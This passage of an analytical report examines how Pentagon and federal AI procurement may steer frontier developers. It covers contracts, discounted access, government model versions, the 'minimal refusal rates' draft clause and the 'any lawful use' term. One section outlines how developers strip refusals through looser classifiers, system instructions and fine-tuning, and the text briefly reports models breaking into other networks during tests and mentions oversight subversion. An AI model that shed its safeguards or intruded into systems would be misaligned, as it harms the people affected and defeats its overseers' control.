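The same caution applies to the Pentagon's 98.9 percent share, because it is a share of potential value. By number of contracts, the Pentagon's share is 76 percent. A few contracts with very high ceilings could account for much of the difference. The Army's 2025 agreement with the data company Palantir, which combined 75 existing contracts, is worth up to $10 billion over ten years, equal to more than a tenth of the potential value in the whole count.

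The reported growth rate is uncertain because two reports give different bases for it. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, say that obligations rose 966 percent from a 2024 base of $355 million. Their earlier report gives a base of $675 million. Only the earlier figure is consistent with 966 percent growth, since growth from $355 million would have been more than 1,900 percent. The $355 million appears to be the potential value from 2022, copied by mistake.

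Spending has clearly risen a lot, but the exact percentage increase is unreliable. The earlier report lists 657 Pentagon contracts for 2024, more than the 489 that the whole government signed in that round, so some of the 2024 figures probably include older contracts. The latest round also covers about ten more months than the one before.

### Who receives the money

Little of this money seems to go directly to the companies that train frontier models. Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC dominate total contract value, according to *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, an article by Dawson, Denford and Desouza that IBM published on the same data. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. The others mostly build, connect and run systems for agencies. Of all vendors, 87 percent hold only one or two contracts.

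Even the best-known military AI companies are small by the standards of the defense industry. Toh and Ayoub put Anduril's defense revenue in fiscal year 2025 at $912 million and Palantir's at $903 million. Lockheed Martin, the largest defense contractor, had $76 billion, and RTX, the second largest, had $35 billion.

The Pentagon also spends heavily on work that supports AI without producing a model. In 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave a startup called Enabled Intelligence a contract worth up to $700 million to label satellite and drone images for training AI systems. The four frontier agreements, by comparison, have a combined ceiling of $800 million.

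Some of the money paid to contractors reaches frontier developers. Anthropic has supplied its models to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. Direct awards therefore understate what developers earn from military work, but contract totals do not show how much of a contractor's fee goes to the developer. This indirect revenue is also a weaker demand signal, because the developer's immediate customer is Palantir or Amazon.

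### Competition with training and repairs

Congress funds the Pentagon through separate accounts, and which account pays for AI software affects how dependable the demand is. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that military commands buy most of their planning and decision software from operations and maintenance funds, which also pay for training, repairs and flight hours. The Pentagon has a dedicated software account, but it is still a limited pilot.

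In 2026, the war with Iran drained those operating funds. By May, the Pentagon had put the war's cost at $29 billion, a figure it acknowledged was incomplete. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, said the service was already cutting exercises, flight hours and instruction for recruits. In June, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $17.3 billion for operating costs and $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". The request had no separate line for AI software, although less than three weeks earlier the president had ordered the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI.

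Lackey wants Congress to add such a line, and he has a commercial interest in it as chief operating officer of Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands. He discloses this and concedes that the broader relief might reach AI software anyway. His prediction that commanders will put software last reflects his position as a seller. His explanation of how the accounts work is more useful, and Caudle's cuts show that those accounts were under pressure.

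Paying from operating funds weakens the demand signal, because these funds generally expire at the end of the fiscal year and cover things that already exist, while research accounts pay for development. A command can subscribe to a finished product, but it has trouble promising a developer that it will still be a customer when the next model is ready. A company deciding what to train for next year has little reason to count on money that can be diverted within a few months because of a war.

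### Growth and reputation

Current revenue may understate the government's influence if companies expect it to become a much larger customer. In March 2026, unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a lasting exclusion would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts in the coming years. They gave no calculation, and readers can't check their motives. If they meant $30 billion over ten years, the loss would average $3 billion a year, which is a little under 4 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October but still much more than the contract ceiling would imply.

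In February 2026, the stock market valued Palantir at $324 billion, which Toh and Ayoub attribute partly to projections that its government revenue can grow much more. But Palantir specializes in government work. Its defense revenue typically grew 54 percent a year between 2016 and 2025, which is very fast for a military contractor but slow for a frontier developer. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by the time it filed its draft stock registration, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, and then to $81 billion in October. Government spending would have to grow at a similar pace to keep its present share.

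Government approval can also attract other customers. A bank or a hospital may reasonably assume that a model cleared for sensitive military work has passed serious security checks. Anthropic's clearance to support classified projects took 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit over its exclusion. There is little direct evidence of how many sales such approval brings.

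There is better evidence for the opposite effect, that official disapproval worries customers. After the government moved to exclude Anthropic, more than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases or to demand extra contractual protections. Companies can be sued over risks they leave out of a prospectus, so they list almost anything that might go wrong. The warning therefore shows that harm is possible, not that it is likely. The customer inquiries are stronger evidence, though they don't show that Anthropic lost sales.

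The government also has power over developers that doesn't come from purchasing. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers until the restrictions ended, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A developer may accommodate the Pentagon partly to stay on good terms with the rest of the government. To outsiders, this would look like the Pentagon's influence as a customer, even if the contract itself had no effect.

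### What exclusion could cost

The Pentagon's greatest financial influence comes through other companies. If it bars a model from its contractors' work, they have to replace that model, and some may drop the developer altogether to be safe. In court filings excerpted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that the blacklisting put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk from Pentagon work alone. He said the loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions", and that revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients could fall by 50 to 100 percent.

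If these estimates are even roughly right, the indirect loss could be several times the direct loss, and both are far larger than the $100 million a year that the 2025 contract could have paid.

These figures are estimates from one side of a lawsuit, though. Anthropic was asking for an emergency order and had an incentive to describe the harm as severe. The judge recorded the figures as what Anthropic "fears". In the same month, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reassured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected.

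The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Amodei relied on a narrow reading of the designation, under which it covered only the use of Anthropic's models as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Rao's estimate allowed for customers who would take the broadest reading and stop doing any business with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Hegseth had announced a ban that broad, covering even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic could therefore lose sales that the rule allowed, because customers were unsure what it covered.

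Some contractors did act. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that their members might have to reengineer the products they sell to the government.

Nobody has seen the full effect of the exclusion. A preliminary order on March 26 suspended the government's actions within a month, and the August judgment mostly favored Anthropic. In September, a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as Nolan reports. Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026 therefore doesn't refute Rao, because the courts blocked much of the exclusion for most of that time. That growth does make the threat matter less, since a $3 billion loss would have been a third of Anthropic's annualized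 revenue at the end of 2025 but only about 4 percent ten months later.

Hegseth had threatened the exclusion before Anthropic gave its final answer, and the company still refused his terms, despite a possible loss in the billions. Other companies may decide differently now that they have seen the threat carried out. The trade associations said their members fear the government could do the same to them, without findings or any process beforehand.

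## What the 2025 Pentagon contracts asked developers for

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements were too small to influence developers through revenue alone, so any influence probably came from what the Pentagon asked for and what it shared. It awarded OpenAI an agreement on June 16 and announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14, each with a $200 million ceiling. HigherGov's entry for Google lists an award value of $1,999,998, the same amount the Pentagon committed to OpenAI at signing.

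### The announcements

The CDAO (2025) said in July that the awards would help the companies "understand and address critical national security needs", which comes close to calling the awards a demand signal. The office did not say what those needs were. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon had not specified which missions the program would support.

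The companies described the work quite differently. OpenAI wrote about health care for service members, data on purchasing programs and "proactive cyber defense", and said every use had to comply with its usage policies. It did not mention warfighting, which the Pentagon's notice of the award listed first. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) mostly listed products Google already sold, such as AI chips and cloud services.

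The other two companies said more about customizing models. Anthropic said it would develop "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data" and exchange performance data with the department. xAI (2025) announced its contract alongside a new government business offering custom models for national security and "custom versions for specific mission sets". It did not say whether the contract paid for any of them.

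Contract documents that The Intercept reported on in September 2026 show that the Pentagon wanted more from the 2025 awards than access to finished products. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* had described the awards as a bet on widely available commercial technology instead of custom military research, which was a reasonable reading of the announcements.

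### Test data and briefings

All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". That wording is too broad to give a developer a target, because almost any tool that saves a military planner time would satisfy it. By contrast, DARPA specified a vocabulary of 1,000 words for its speech program in the 1970s.

The terms on sharing test datasets and briefings could influence a model more. A developer that has a military test can run it on each candidate model, see where the model fails, and then collect or write training examples of the same kind of task. Even without such training, the developer can use the test to choose between two candidates that look equally good to commercial customers. Briefings on missions and threats influence a model less directly. The company's staff learn from them which problems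 the Pentagon would pay to solve.

DARPA's shared speech tests of the 1980s steered research this way, but participants could see which methods scored best and copy them. The released terms that The Intercept describes don't set up a similar contest between the four companies. In a July 2026 letter, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, was still asking Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what internal tests the Pentagon used to compare models from different providers. The 2025 terms allow the Pentagon to share this material but don't require it to, so it's unclear from them whether any company received a dataset.

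Secrecy limits what a developer can do with military data. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, warns in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that outsiders may be able to extract critical military data from a model fine-tuned on it just by observing the model's predictions. A developer therefore has good reason to keep such data out of its public models and use it only in a separate government version. Developers can use test results more widely. An engineer who learns that a model misreads supply tables can fix the problem with invented tables, and every customer gets the improvement.

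Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its model weights. Without the weights, the Pentagon cannot retrain a model itself and has to ask the developer to do it. The developer can refuse, but it can also build the different model the Pentagon asks for.

The contracts name three fields for "iterative refinement": intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Intelligence analysis suggests military use, and cybersecurity could mean either defense or attack. Autonomous systems are the most contentious. Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that companies had claimed firm limits on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". Her criticism has some merit, since the companies did not publicize that wording. But the phrase also covers unarmed vehicles and perhaps software agents, so it does not prove that any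 company agreed to build a weapon.

The companies also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting frontier AI, describe likely future uses and forecast how the technology will develop. Google agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy staff from all four companies were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, games that simulate a crisis or battle.

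This makes it harder to tell whether officials or developers are setting the direction. If a developer tells officials that its next model will be good at running teams of agents, and officials then ask for teams of agents, the request will look like military demand even though it began as the developer's plan. Mowery and Rosenberg complained that researchers credited demand with too many inventions, and exchanges like this make that mistake easy to repeat.

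### Risk forecasting

The companies also agreed to conduct "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting what could go wrong with future models and imagining how people might misuse them. Of the released terms, this one is most clearly about safety. It could influence a developer if preparing forecasts for the Pentagon led the company to look for dangers it would otherwise have ignored.

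That effect is probably small, because developers already had reasons to test their models. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplemented the tests under its own safety framework with outside assessments of offensive hacking, deception and "oversight subversion", in which a model undermines the people supervising it.

Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told The Intercept that developers' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and tend to emphasize risks that benefit the developers, such as an AI arms race. A company that convinces the Pentagon it is in such a race gives it a reason to buy more AI. Khlaaf considers it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products, and she wants independent assessments instead. The Brennan Center has a similar concern about industry leaders who help shape the buying, testing and oversight of technologies in which they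 have a financial stake.

In the contracts, the Pentagon justifies the forecasts as a way to "avoid strategic surprise". This is a good reason to consult developers, who know what they plan to train and can study a new model before anyone outside has access to it. An independent assessor can test a finished model but has little evidence about one that does not exist yet. Forecasts therefore add to independent testing but do not replace it.

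Khlaaf also cites recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests, as a reason to doubt that the developers are fit to help design safeguards. The incidents do suggest poor control. But the developers disclosed them themselves, which supports the view that they have information about risks that the government would struggle to get elsewhere.

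Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's earlier AI center, told DefenseScoop that confidence in a model should come from both the company's internal tests and the government's own. This seems better than relying on either alone, but it requires the government to be able to do its share of the testing. Khlaaf noted that the Pentagon had recently cut its operational testing office in half. When DefenseScoop asked how the CDAO had vetted the four companies' models before the awards, an official replied that the office was following "risk management practices" and declined to elaborate.

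### Engineers and safeguards

OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, which extended its agreement to classified networks, also called for embedded engineers. This demand was not unusual, since xAI had advertised "forward deployed" engineers with government clearances in July 2025 as part of its standard offer to agencies. Engineers in a military headquarters will mostly hear about military problems, so embedding them there favors military use.

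OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the amendment, adds that safety and alignment researchers with clearances will be "in the loop" and will "help improve systems over time". If they are, what OpenAI learns from military use will reach people who work on making its models safe. They might also notice misuse that an engineer sent to help a commander would be reluctant to report.

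Military demand may have steered OpenAI toward safety work. In its statement, OpenAI wrote that it had held back from classified work because its safeguards were not ready, and that it had since been "working hard" to make a classified deployment possible. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI says it will run and update the classifiers itself, to verify that nobody uses its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If this account is accurate, the prospect of a military sale led the company to build monitoring tools that it might otherwise have built later or not at all.

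The tools surround the model and need not change it, so even this would not steer the model itself. OpenAI gave this account while defending an unpopular deal. The amendment's "System Oversight" section might confirm the account, but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the documents about Google and xAI, but that is weak evidence about those companies' safeguards, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

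### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon's most direct known request to change a model's behavior is in P00003, a document that expands the 2025 agreement with OpenAI and that both sides now describe as a draft. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the document lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets" among OpenAI's deliverables. The document defines Mission Models as OpenAI models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". There is no indication of what the problem sets are or which requests the models should stop refusing.

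There were good reasons to think the document was final. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the refusal clause was the signed version.

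Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the government would supply the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, promised a full explanation of the error and then stopped replying. Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI appears to have published the final version by early December 2026.

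OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the language, OpenAI had rejected it, and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

OpenAI's account is plausible. The February 6 signature shows that the company accepted some version of P00003, not necessarily the released one, and someone handling hundreds of pages could easily release the wrong file. However, the Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the signed text, and it has not done so, which is a reason for some doubt. Bliss's denial is also narrower than Evans's. It would be true even if the contract asked for the same thing in different words, or if an earlier version contained the phrase and a later one replaced it.

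OpenAI says the Pentagon did ask for a model that rarely refuses, so the draft is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not that OpenAI built it. The February 27 amendment still has the heading about Mission Models, but all the text beneath it is redacted. OpenAI therefore probably still owes the Pentagon some work on national security models, though the public can't see what those models must do.

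### How a developer lowers refusals

OpenAI (2023) divides the development of a model like GPT-4 into three parts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict and reason from a very large dataset. In post-training, the company adjusts how the model behaves, partly using people's ratings of its answers. Safety systems, including usage policies, govern how people may use the product. Refusals come mostly from post-training and safety systems. OpenAI describes the behavior it intends in its Model Spec, which it uses in training and evaluation, and a model learns from that training to decline certain requests. A classifier may also block a request that the model would have answered.

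A developer that wants fewer refusals can start with the easiest change, making the classifiers less strict. It can also give the model standing instructions that its users are authorized military staff, so that a question about explosives no longer looks suspicious. If that isn't enough, it can fine-tune the model on examples of requests it used to decline, each paired with a full answer. It could also go back to a version from before the refusal training and train it differently.

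None of these changes gives the model a new skill. A model that refuses to explain how a piece of malicious software works may well have learned how during pre-training, in which case the developer only has to stop it from refusing. OpenAI already gives some outside testers "models with fewer mitigations", so versions that refuse less can exist before any military customer asks for them. Teaching a model a new skill, such as reading an unfamiliar type of radar image, could require the company to collect data, pay specialists to label it and run much more training, with no guarantee of success.

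Training a model to stop refusing requests in one area may make it more compliant in others, so the company has to test it again. The company also has to keep the public from using the new version. If the model never learned the skill it was refusing to use, removing the refusal only makes it give bad answers confidently.

How much safety a developer gives up depends on which refusals it removes. In the invented example earlier, a model refused 15 percent of network defenders' requests. Suppose it refused 150 of 1,000 requests, misclassifying ordinary defensive work as an attack in 130 cases and correctly declining something dangerous in the other 20. If the developer removes only the mistaken refusals, the refusal rate falls to 2 percent and the model becomes more useful without becoming less safe. But "minimal" suggests a rate as close to zero as possible, and the developer can get below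 2 percent only by removing correct refusals too.

Khlaaf told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". The draft sets no number and describes no test, so it doesn't settle whether she is right. The Pentagon may have been thinking mainly of ordinary military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes. A commander whose planning software refused such a request during an operation would call the software unreliable, although many people outside the military would call the refusal a sensible safeguard.

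OpenAI could train a model to answer more military questions without breaking its public promises, as long as it kept its classifiers and some refusals. In its February statement, OpenAI said it would not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. It also claimed that other AI companies had reduced or removed their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI named no company and was comparing itself with competitors, but if the claim is true, the Pentagon was asking OpenAI for something it could already get from other companies.

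### What the redactions hide

The readable parts of the documents mostly cover what the Pentagon asked for in July 2025, before it had much experience with these models. Later amendments added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Those additions are probably a better guide to what the Pentagon wants now, since officials wrote them after months of work with the companies. They could include new capabilities, more of the same workshops or better security, and each would suggest a different direction for military demand.

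The documents also don't show whether anything the companies built or learned for the Pentagon reached a commercial product. Anthropic's plan to fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data is the clearest public statement that a model would change, but there is no public account of what resulted from it before the company's relationship with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026.

Members of Congress have also had trouble finding out what the Pentagon asked for. In September 2025, two months after xAI's award, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) published her request for an explanation of the company's scope of work. By July 2026, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks, but Warren wrote that Congress still had no meaningful details. She asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February and whether all eight companies had accepted the same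 language. She also asked for the full text of each agreement, "including any modifications proposed during the negotiation processes". That request would have covered the refusal clause, which The Intercept's lawsuit made public two months later.

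## Government versions of commercial models and discounted access for agencies

The contract documents don't show whether any model changed, and a buyer can't tell from the product name either, because developers use labels like "for government" for three different things. Some products are the ordinary commercial model running on government-approved servers. Others are the same model with different settings, such as standing instructions, looser filters or separate usage rules. A few are models that the developer has trained further for government work, and only this extra training changes the model itself.

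### What the government versions are

ChatGPT Gov is OpenAI's ordinary model on approved servers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), agencies run it in their own part of Microsoft's cloud, it uses GPT-4o (the company's flagship model at the time), and the usual usage policies apply. Agencies get more control over security and privacy, and OpenAI doesn't have to build a different model.

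Gemini for Government seems to be the same sort of product with more software around it. *Introducing 'Gemini for Government'* (Dahut, 2025) lists Google's Gemini models, a search tool, image and video generation and ready-made agents, all on Google's accredited commercial cloud. The package also works with a Google service that lets agencies "tune or ground their own models". (Grounding means connecting a model to a set of documents so that its answers draw on them.) An agency that tunes a model this way trains it further for government work, but this doesn't change Google's next Gemini.

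Anthropic probably gave its Claude Gov models additional training. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes a "custom set" of models, based on feedback from government customers, that only people working in classified environments can use. Anthropic says they refuse less when the material is classified, understand intelligence and defense documents better, know more of the languages and dialects that matter for national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. Standing instructions might be enough to reduce refusals, but settings alone probably couldn't teach a model a dialect, so Anthropic presumably trained the models on relevant text. The announcement doesn't explain how the company made them or how far they differ from commercial ones.

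Even so, this is the clearest public statement that requests from a government led a developer to change a model. Most of the changes serve intelligence analysis. The lower refusal rate need not make the models more dangerous, since an analyst with a clearance gains nothing from a chatbot that balks at a document marked secret. Anthropic says the models went through the same safety testing as its others. It doesn't say whether any of the work found its way into later commercial models. (Claude for Government, which agencies get through the GSA, is a separate product despite the name.)

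xAI sells different kinds of product under one label. It launched the line in July 2025 as "Grok For Government", the wording quoted in Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025), and now calls it xAI for Government. Much of it is the commercial Grok with search and other tools, and xAI offers custom models only to "specific customers". Then, in December 2025, xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) promised "government-optimized foundation models" for classified work. "Optimized" could mean further training on military material. It could also mean a faster model or one with different instructions, and xAI was describing something it would provide in the future. The company also offered military users real-time information from the social network X, which affects what the model can look up but not what it has learned.

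None of the four products is clearly the commercial model with different settings. This may only be because developers don't advertise such changes, since a changed instruction or a looser filter would attract little interest.

### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff who use these models do so through GenAI.mil, a platform that the department launched in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The platform handles sensitive but unclassified material, and its first product was Gemini for Government. By early July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). That is more than half of its intended users in about seven months, though the count doesn't show how often they use it.

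ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal on August 31. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon had planned to add Claude too, until its dispute with Anthropic. The department described OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, as both "a familiar commercial experience" and "tailored to warfighter needs". The tailoring may only involve settings or which features are available, because the intended uses are planning, policy, logistics and administration. Someone familiar with OpenAI's work gave the example of travel forms, which a model can fill in without military training data.

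xAI had announced its selection for the platform on December 22, so Grok took more than eight months to arrive. Delays like this help explain why some officials find the government's tools worse than the ones they have at home. One of them told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription did the work of four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no API (a connection through which other programs can use the model), the official said, and no way to build agents or to use the model inside email. The complaint about agents is puzzling, since in July the GenAI.mil task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them. Perhaps only some users had the feature. Another official was keener, and had banned staff from bringing in any work that they had not run through AI at least once.

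The unhappy official wants what office workers outside government can already buy. This complaint gives developers a reason to finish the connections and security approvals sooner, but not to train a different model. GenAI.mil therefore gives developers a very large group of users but does not meet the condition that the buyer wants something other customers do not.

The platform could still influence developers through competition. Staff can switch to whichever of the three companies' models works best, and the Pentagon can see which one they choose. This competition rewards general quality, which commercial customers also reward.

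### Models for a dollar or less

The $1 ChatGPT deal was part of OneGov, a GSA program that also gave agencies access to other companies' AI at almost no cost. The GSA started OneGov in April 2025, according to MeriTalk, and by late that summer three frontier developers had signed up.

| Developer | Price in 2025 | What happened at the end of the term |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50 percent off usage through December 2028 |
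| Anthropic | $1 per agency or per user | One-month extension, then 40 percent off usage |
| Google | $0.47 per agency for a year | Two extensions, the latest to February 28, 2027 |

Reports differ on whether Anthropic charged $1 per agency (FedScoop's *Google’s ‘Gemini for Government’ offers AI platform to federal agencies*) or $1 per user (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). xAI joined OneGov later, with the lowest price and longest term of any deal up to that point, according to the GSA announcement covered in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*.

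The discounted offers brought in almost no revenue. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies that reported using or testing AI in 2025. If every one of them had bought Gemini for Government, Google would have received $19.27. Anthropic's price is disputed, but even at $1 for each of about 3.5 million federal employees, the company would have earned $3.5 million, or 0.004 percent of its annualized revenue in October 2026.

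Developers gave up more than they earned on these discounted deals, but the amount was small compared with their revenue. Under the new deal, OpenAI waives a license fee of $15 a month per user, as Will (2026) reports in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. For a million users, the waived fees would total $180 million a year, or about 0.4 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

Constellation Research's *Google Cloud's Gemini for Government ups the LLM price war* attributes the low prices to a fight for usage and market share, and the number of users does seem to have grown. In January 2025, OpenAI reported more than 90,000 users in federal, state and local government since the start of 2024. By September 2026, a million or more employees had access. The later figure counts access rather than use, so the real growth is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many agencies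 are also still experimenting. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the AI uses for which agencies gave deployment information were in the pilot or pre-pilot stage.

A developer might also hope to learn what government workers need, though the GSA has limited this. Since October 2026, it has been putting a clause into new AI contracts that protects government data, including, roughly, information that reveals how the government operates (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). A developer would want such information when deciding what to build for agencies. Company staff who train government employees and help install the software can still learn a good deal from conversation.

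When an agency pays $1 for access, the developer's reason to meet its requests is probably almost entirely the money it expects to earn after the discount ends. If the agency wants the product changed, the only leverage its spending gives it is the prospect of a later contract at a normal price.

The new OpenAI and Anthropic deals improve this by charging agencies per token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, so a company earns more when employees use its model more. Under the $1 deals, extra use only added to the company's costs. Usage pricing gives developers a reason to find out which government tasks consume the most tokens and to improve their models at those tasks. I expect these to be coding and long-running agent work, which businesses are paying for anyway.

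### Savings and dependence

The GSA argues that OneGov saves money. In September 2026, the agency put the total savings at nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or $400 per employee. These are true savings only if agencies would otherwise have spent that much, which seems unlikely. By the Brookings count of contracts, the whole government was committing about $2.9 billion a year to AI, so the claimed savings on these tools equal about half a year of all federal AI contracting. Agencies probably got a lot of software that they would not have bought at full price. They may well have benefited from it, but by less than the discount.

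Critics worry that cheap access will make agencies dependent. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, writes that agencies were dealing with their dependence on promotional prices as the first deals ran out. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, warns that free offers come with costs, comparing the AI deals with an earlier offer from Microsoft. After a series of foreign cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft pledged the government $150 million in technical services and a "free" security upgrade.

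Agencies could become dependent on one AI company as their employees build custom chatbots and agents on its tools and connect them to agency files, because switching would mean redoing much of this work. OpenAI and Google both acknowledged the problem by signing a July 2026 letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of its arguments, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, was that such models help users avoid being locked in to a single provider.

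The renewals so far don't appear to have locked agencies into high prices. Agencies now pay more than a dollar, but they get large discounts with no minimum purchase, and Google has kept extending its offer. Several companies sell models of similar quality, so a company that raised its price sharply would risk losing agencies' business.

Unpredictable bills may be the bigger problem. Wilkinson cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that usage pricing makes costs hard to forecast, and an analyst at Forrester, another research firm, notes that a few heavy users can account for much of the total. A company can adjust its budget during the year, but federal agencies start theirs a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, according to Brookings, when nobody knows which models will exist. An agency that has underestimated its use may have to ration the tool just as its employees come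 to rely on it.

### The rules against "woke AI"

An agency that pays little for a model has little influence over it, but a rule that covers every federal purchase could have more. In July 2025, President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers. The order is a good test of whether purchasing rules can affect a model's behavior, because it concerns what the model says and not where it runs.

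In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order, mostly by requesting documents from vendors, such as usage policies and model descriptions. The GSA's contract clause, mandatory since October 19, 2026, takes a similar approach. According to Will, contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to acknowledge uncertainty. On request, they must also provide documentation and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles, although the GSA cut the list of those principles from the final text. The government keeps the right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". The Pentagon issued its own guidance to acquisition leaders that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

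These requirements are weak. A developer was presumably already trying to make an accurate model, so it can make reasonable efforts toward accuracy without changing anything. Jessica Tillipman, who runs the government procurement law program at George Washington University, told Will that the GSA's revisions "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Contractors had objected to an earlier draft for similar reasons. One industry coalition said companies that only operate another firm's model cannot guarantee that it is neutral.

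But the vagueness could make the clause more powerful. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that "ideological content" could mean different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final text leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, but that an official could still "force the hand of a vendor". A company that can't tell what counts as a violation may train its model to avoid certain subjects, even if no official asks it to.

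The debate over the clause has been about definitions, paperwork and liability, and it doesn't show whether any developer has changed a model because of the order. Such a change would be hard to trace to the order, because developers also have commercial reasons to make a chatbot politically balanced when people of every party pay for it. They could also satisfy an agency by adding a standing instruction to the government version without changing the underlying model.

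One way to check would be to ask the government and commercial versions of a model the same political questions. If only the government version had become more guarded, the purchasing rules would be the likely reason. But a developer may find it cheaper to maintain a single model and make the change for everybody. The order would then have much more influence, but this comparison would not show it.

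## The "any lawful use" requirement and the exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon has also used its contracts to settle who decides how it uses a model. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. The term lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the seller's policy forbids. Hegseth put the order under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", as the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted.

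The "any lawful use" requirement differs from a request for a capability because the developer can comply by deleting a few lines from a usage policy and delivering the same model. The requirement could still affect training indirectly if the model refuses requests that the contract now allows and the customer complains.

### How the dispute developed

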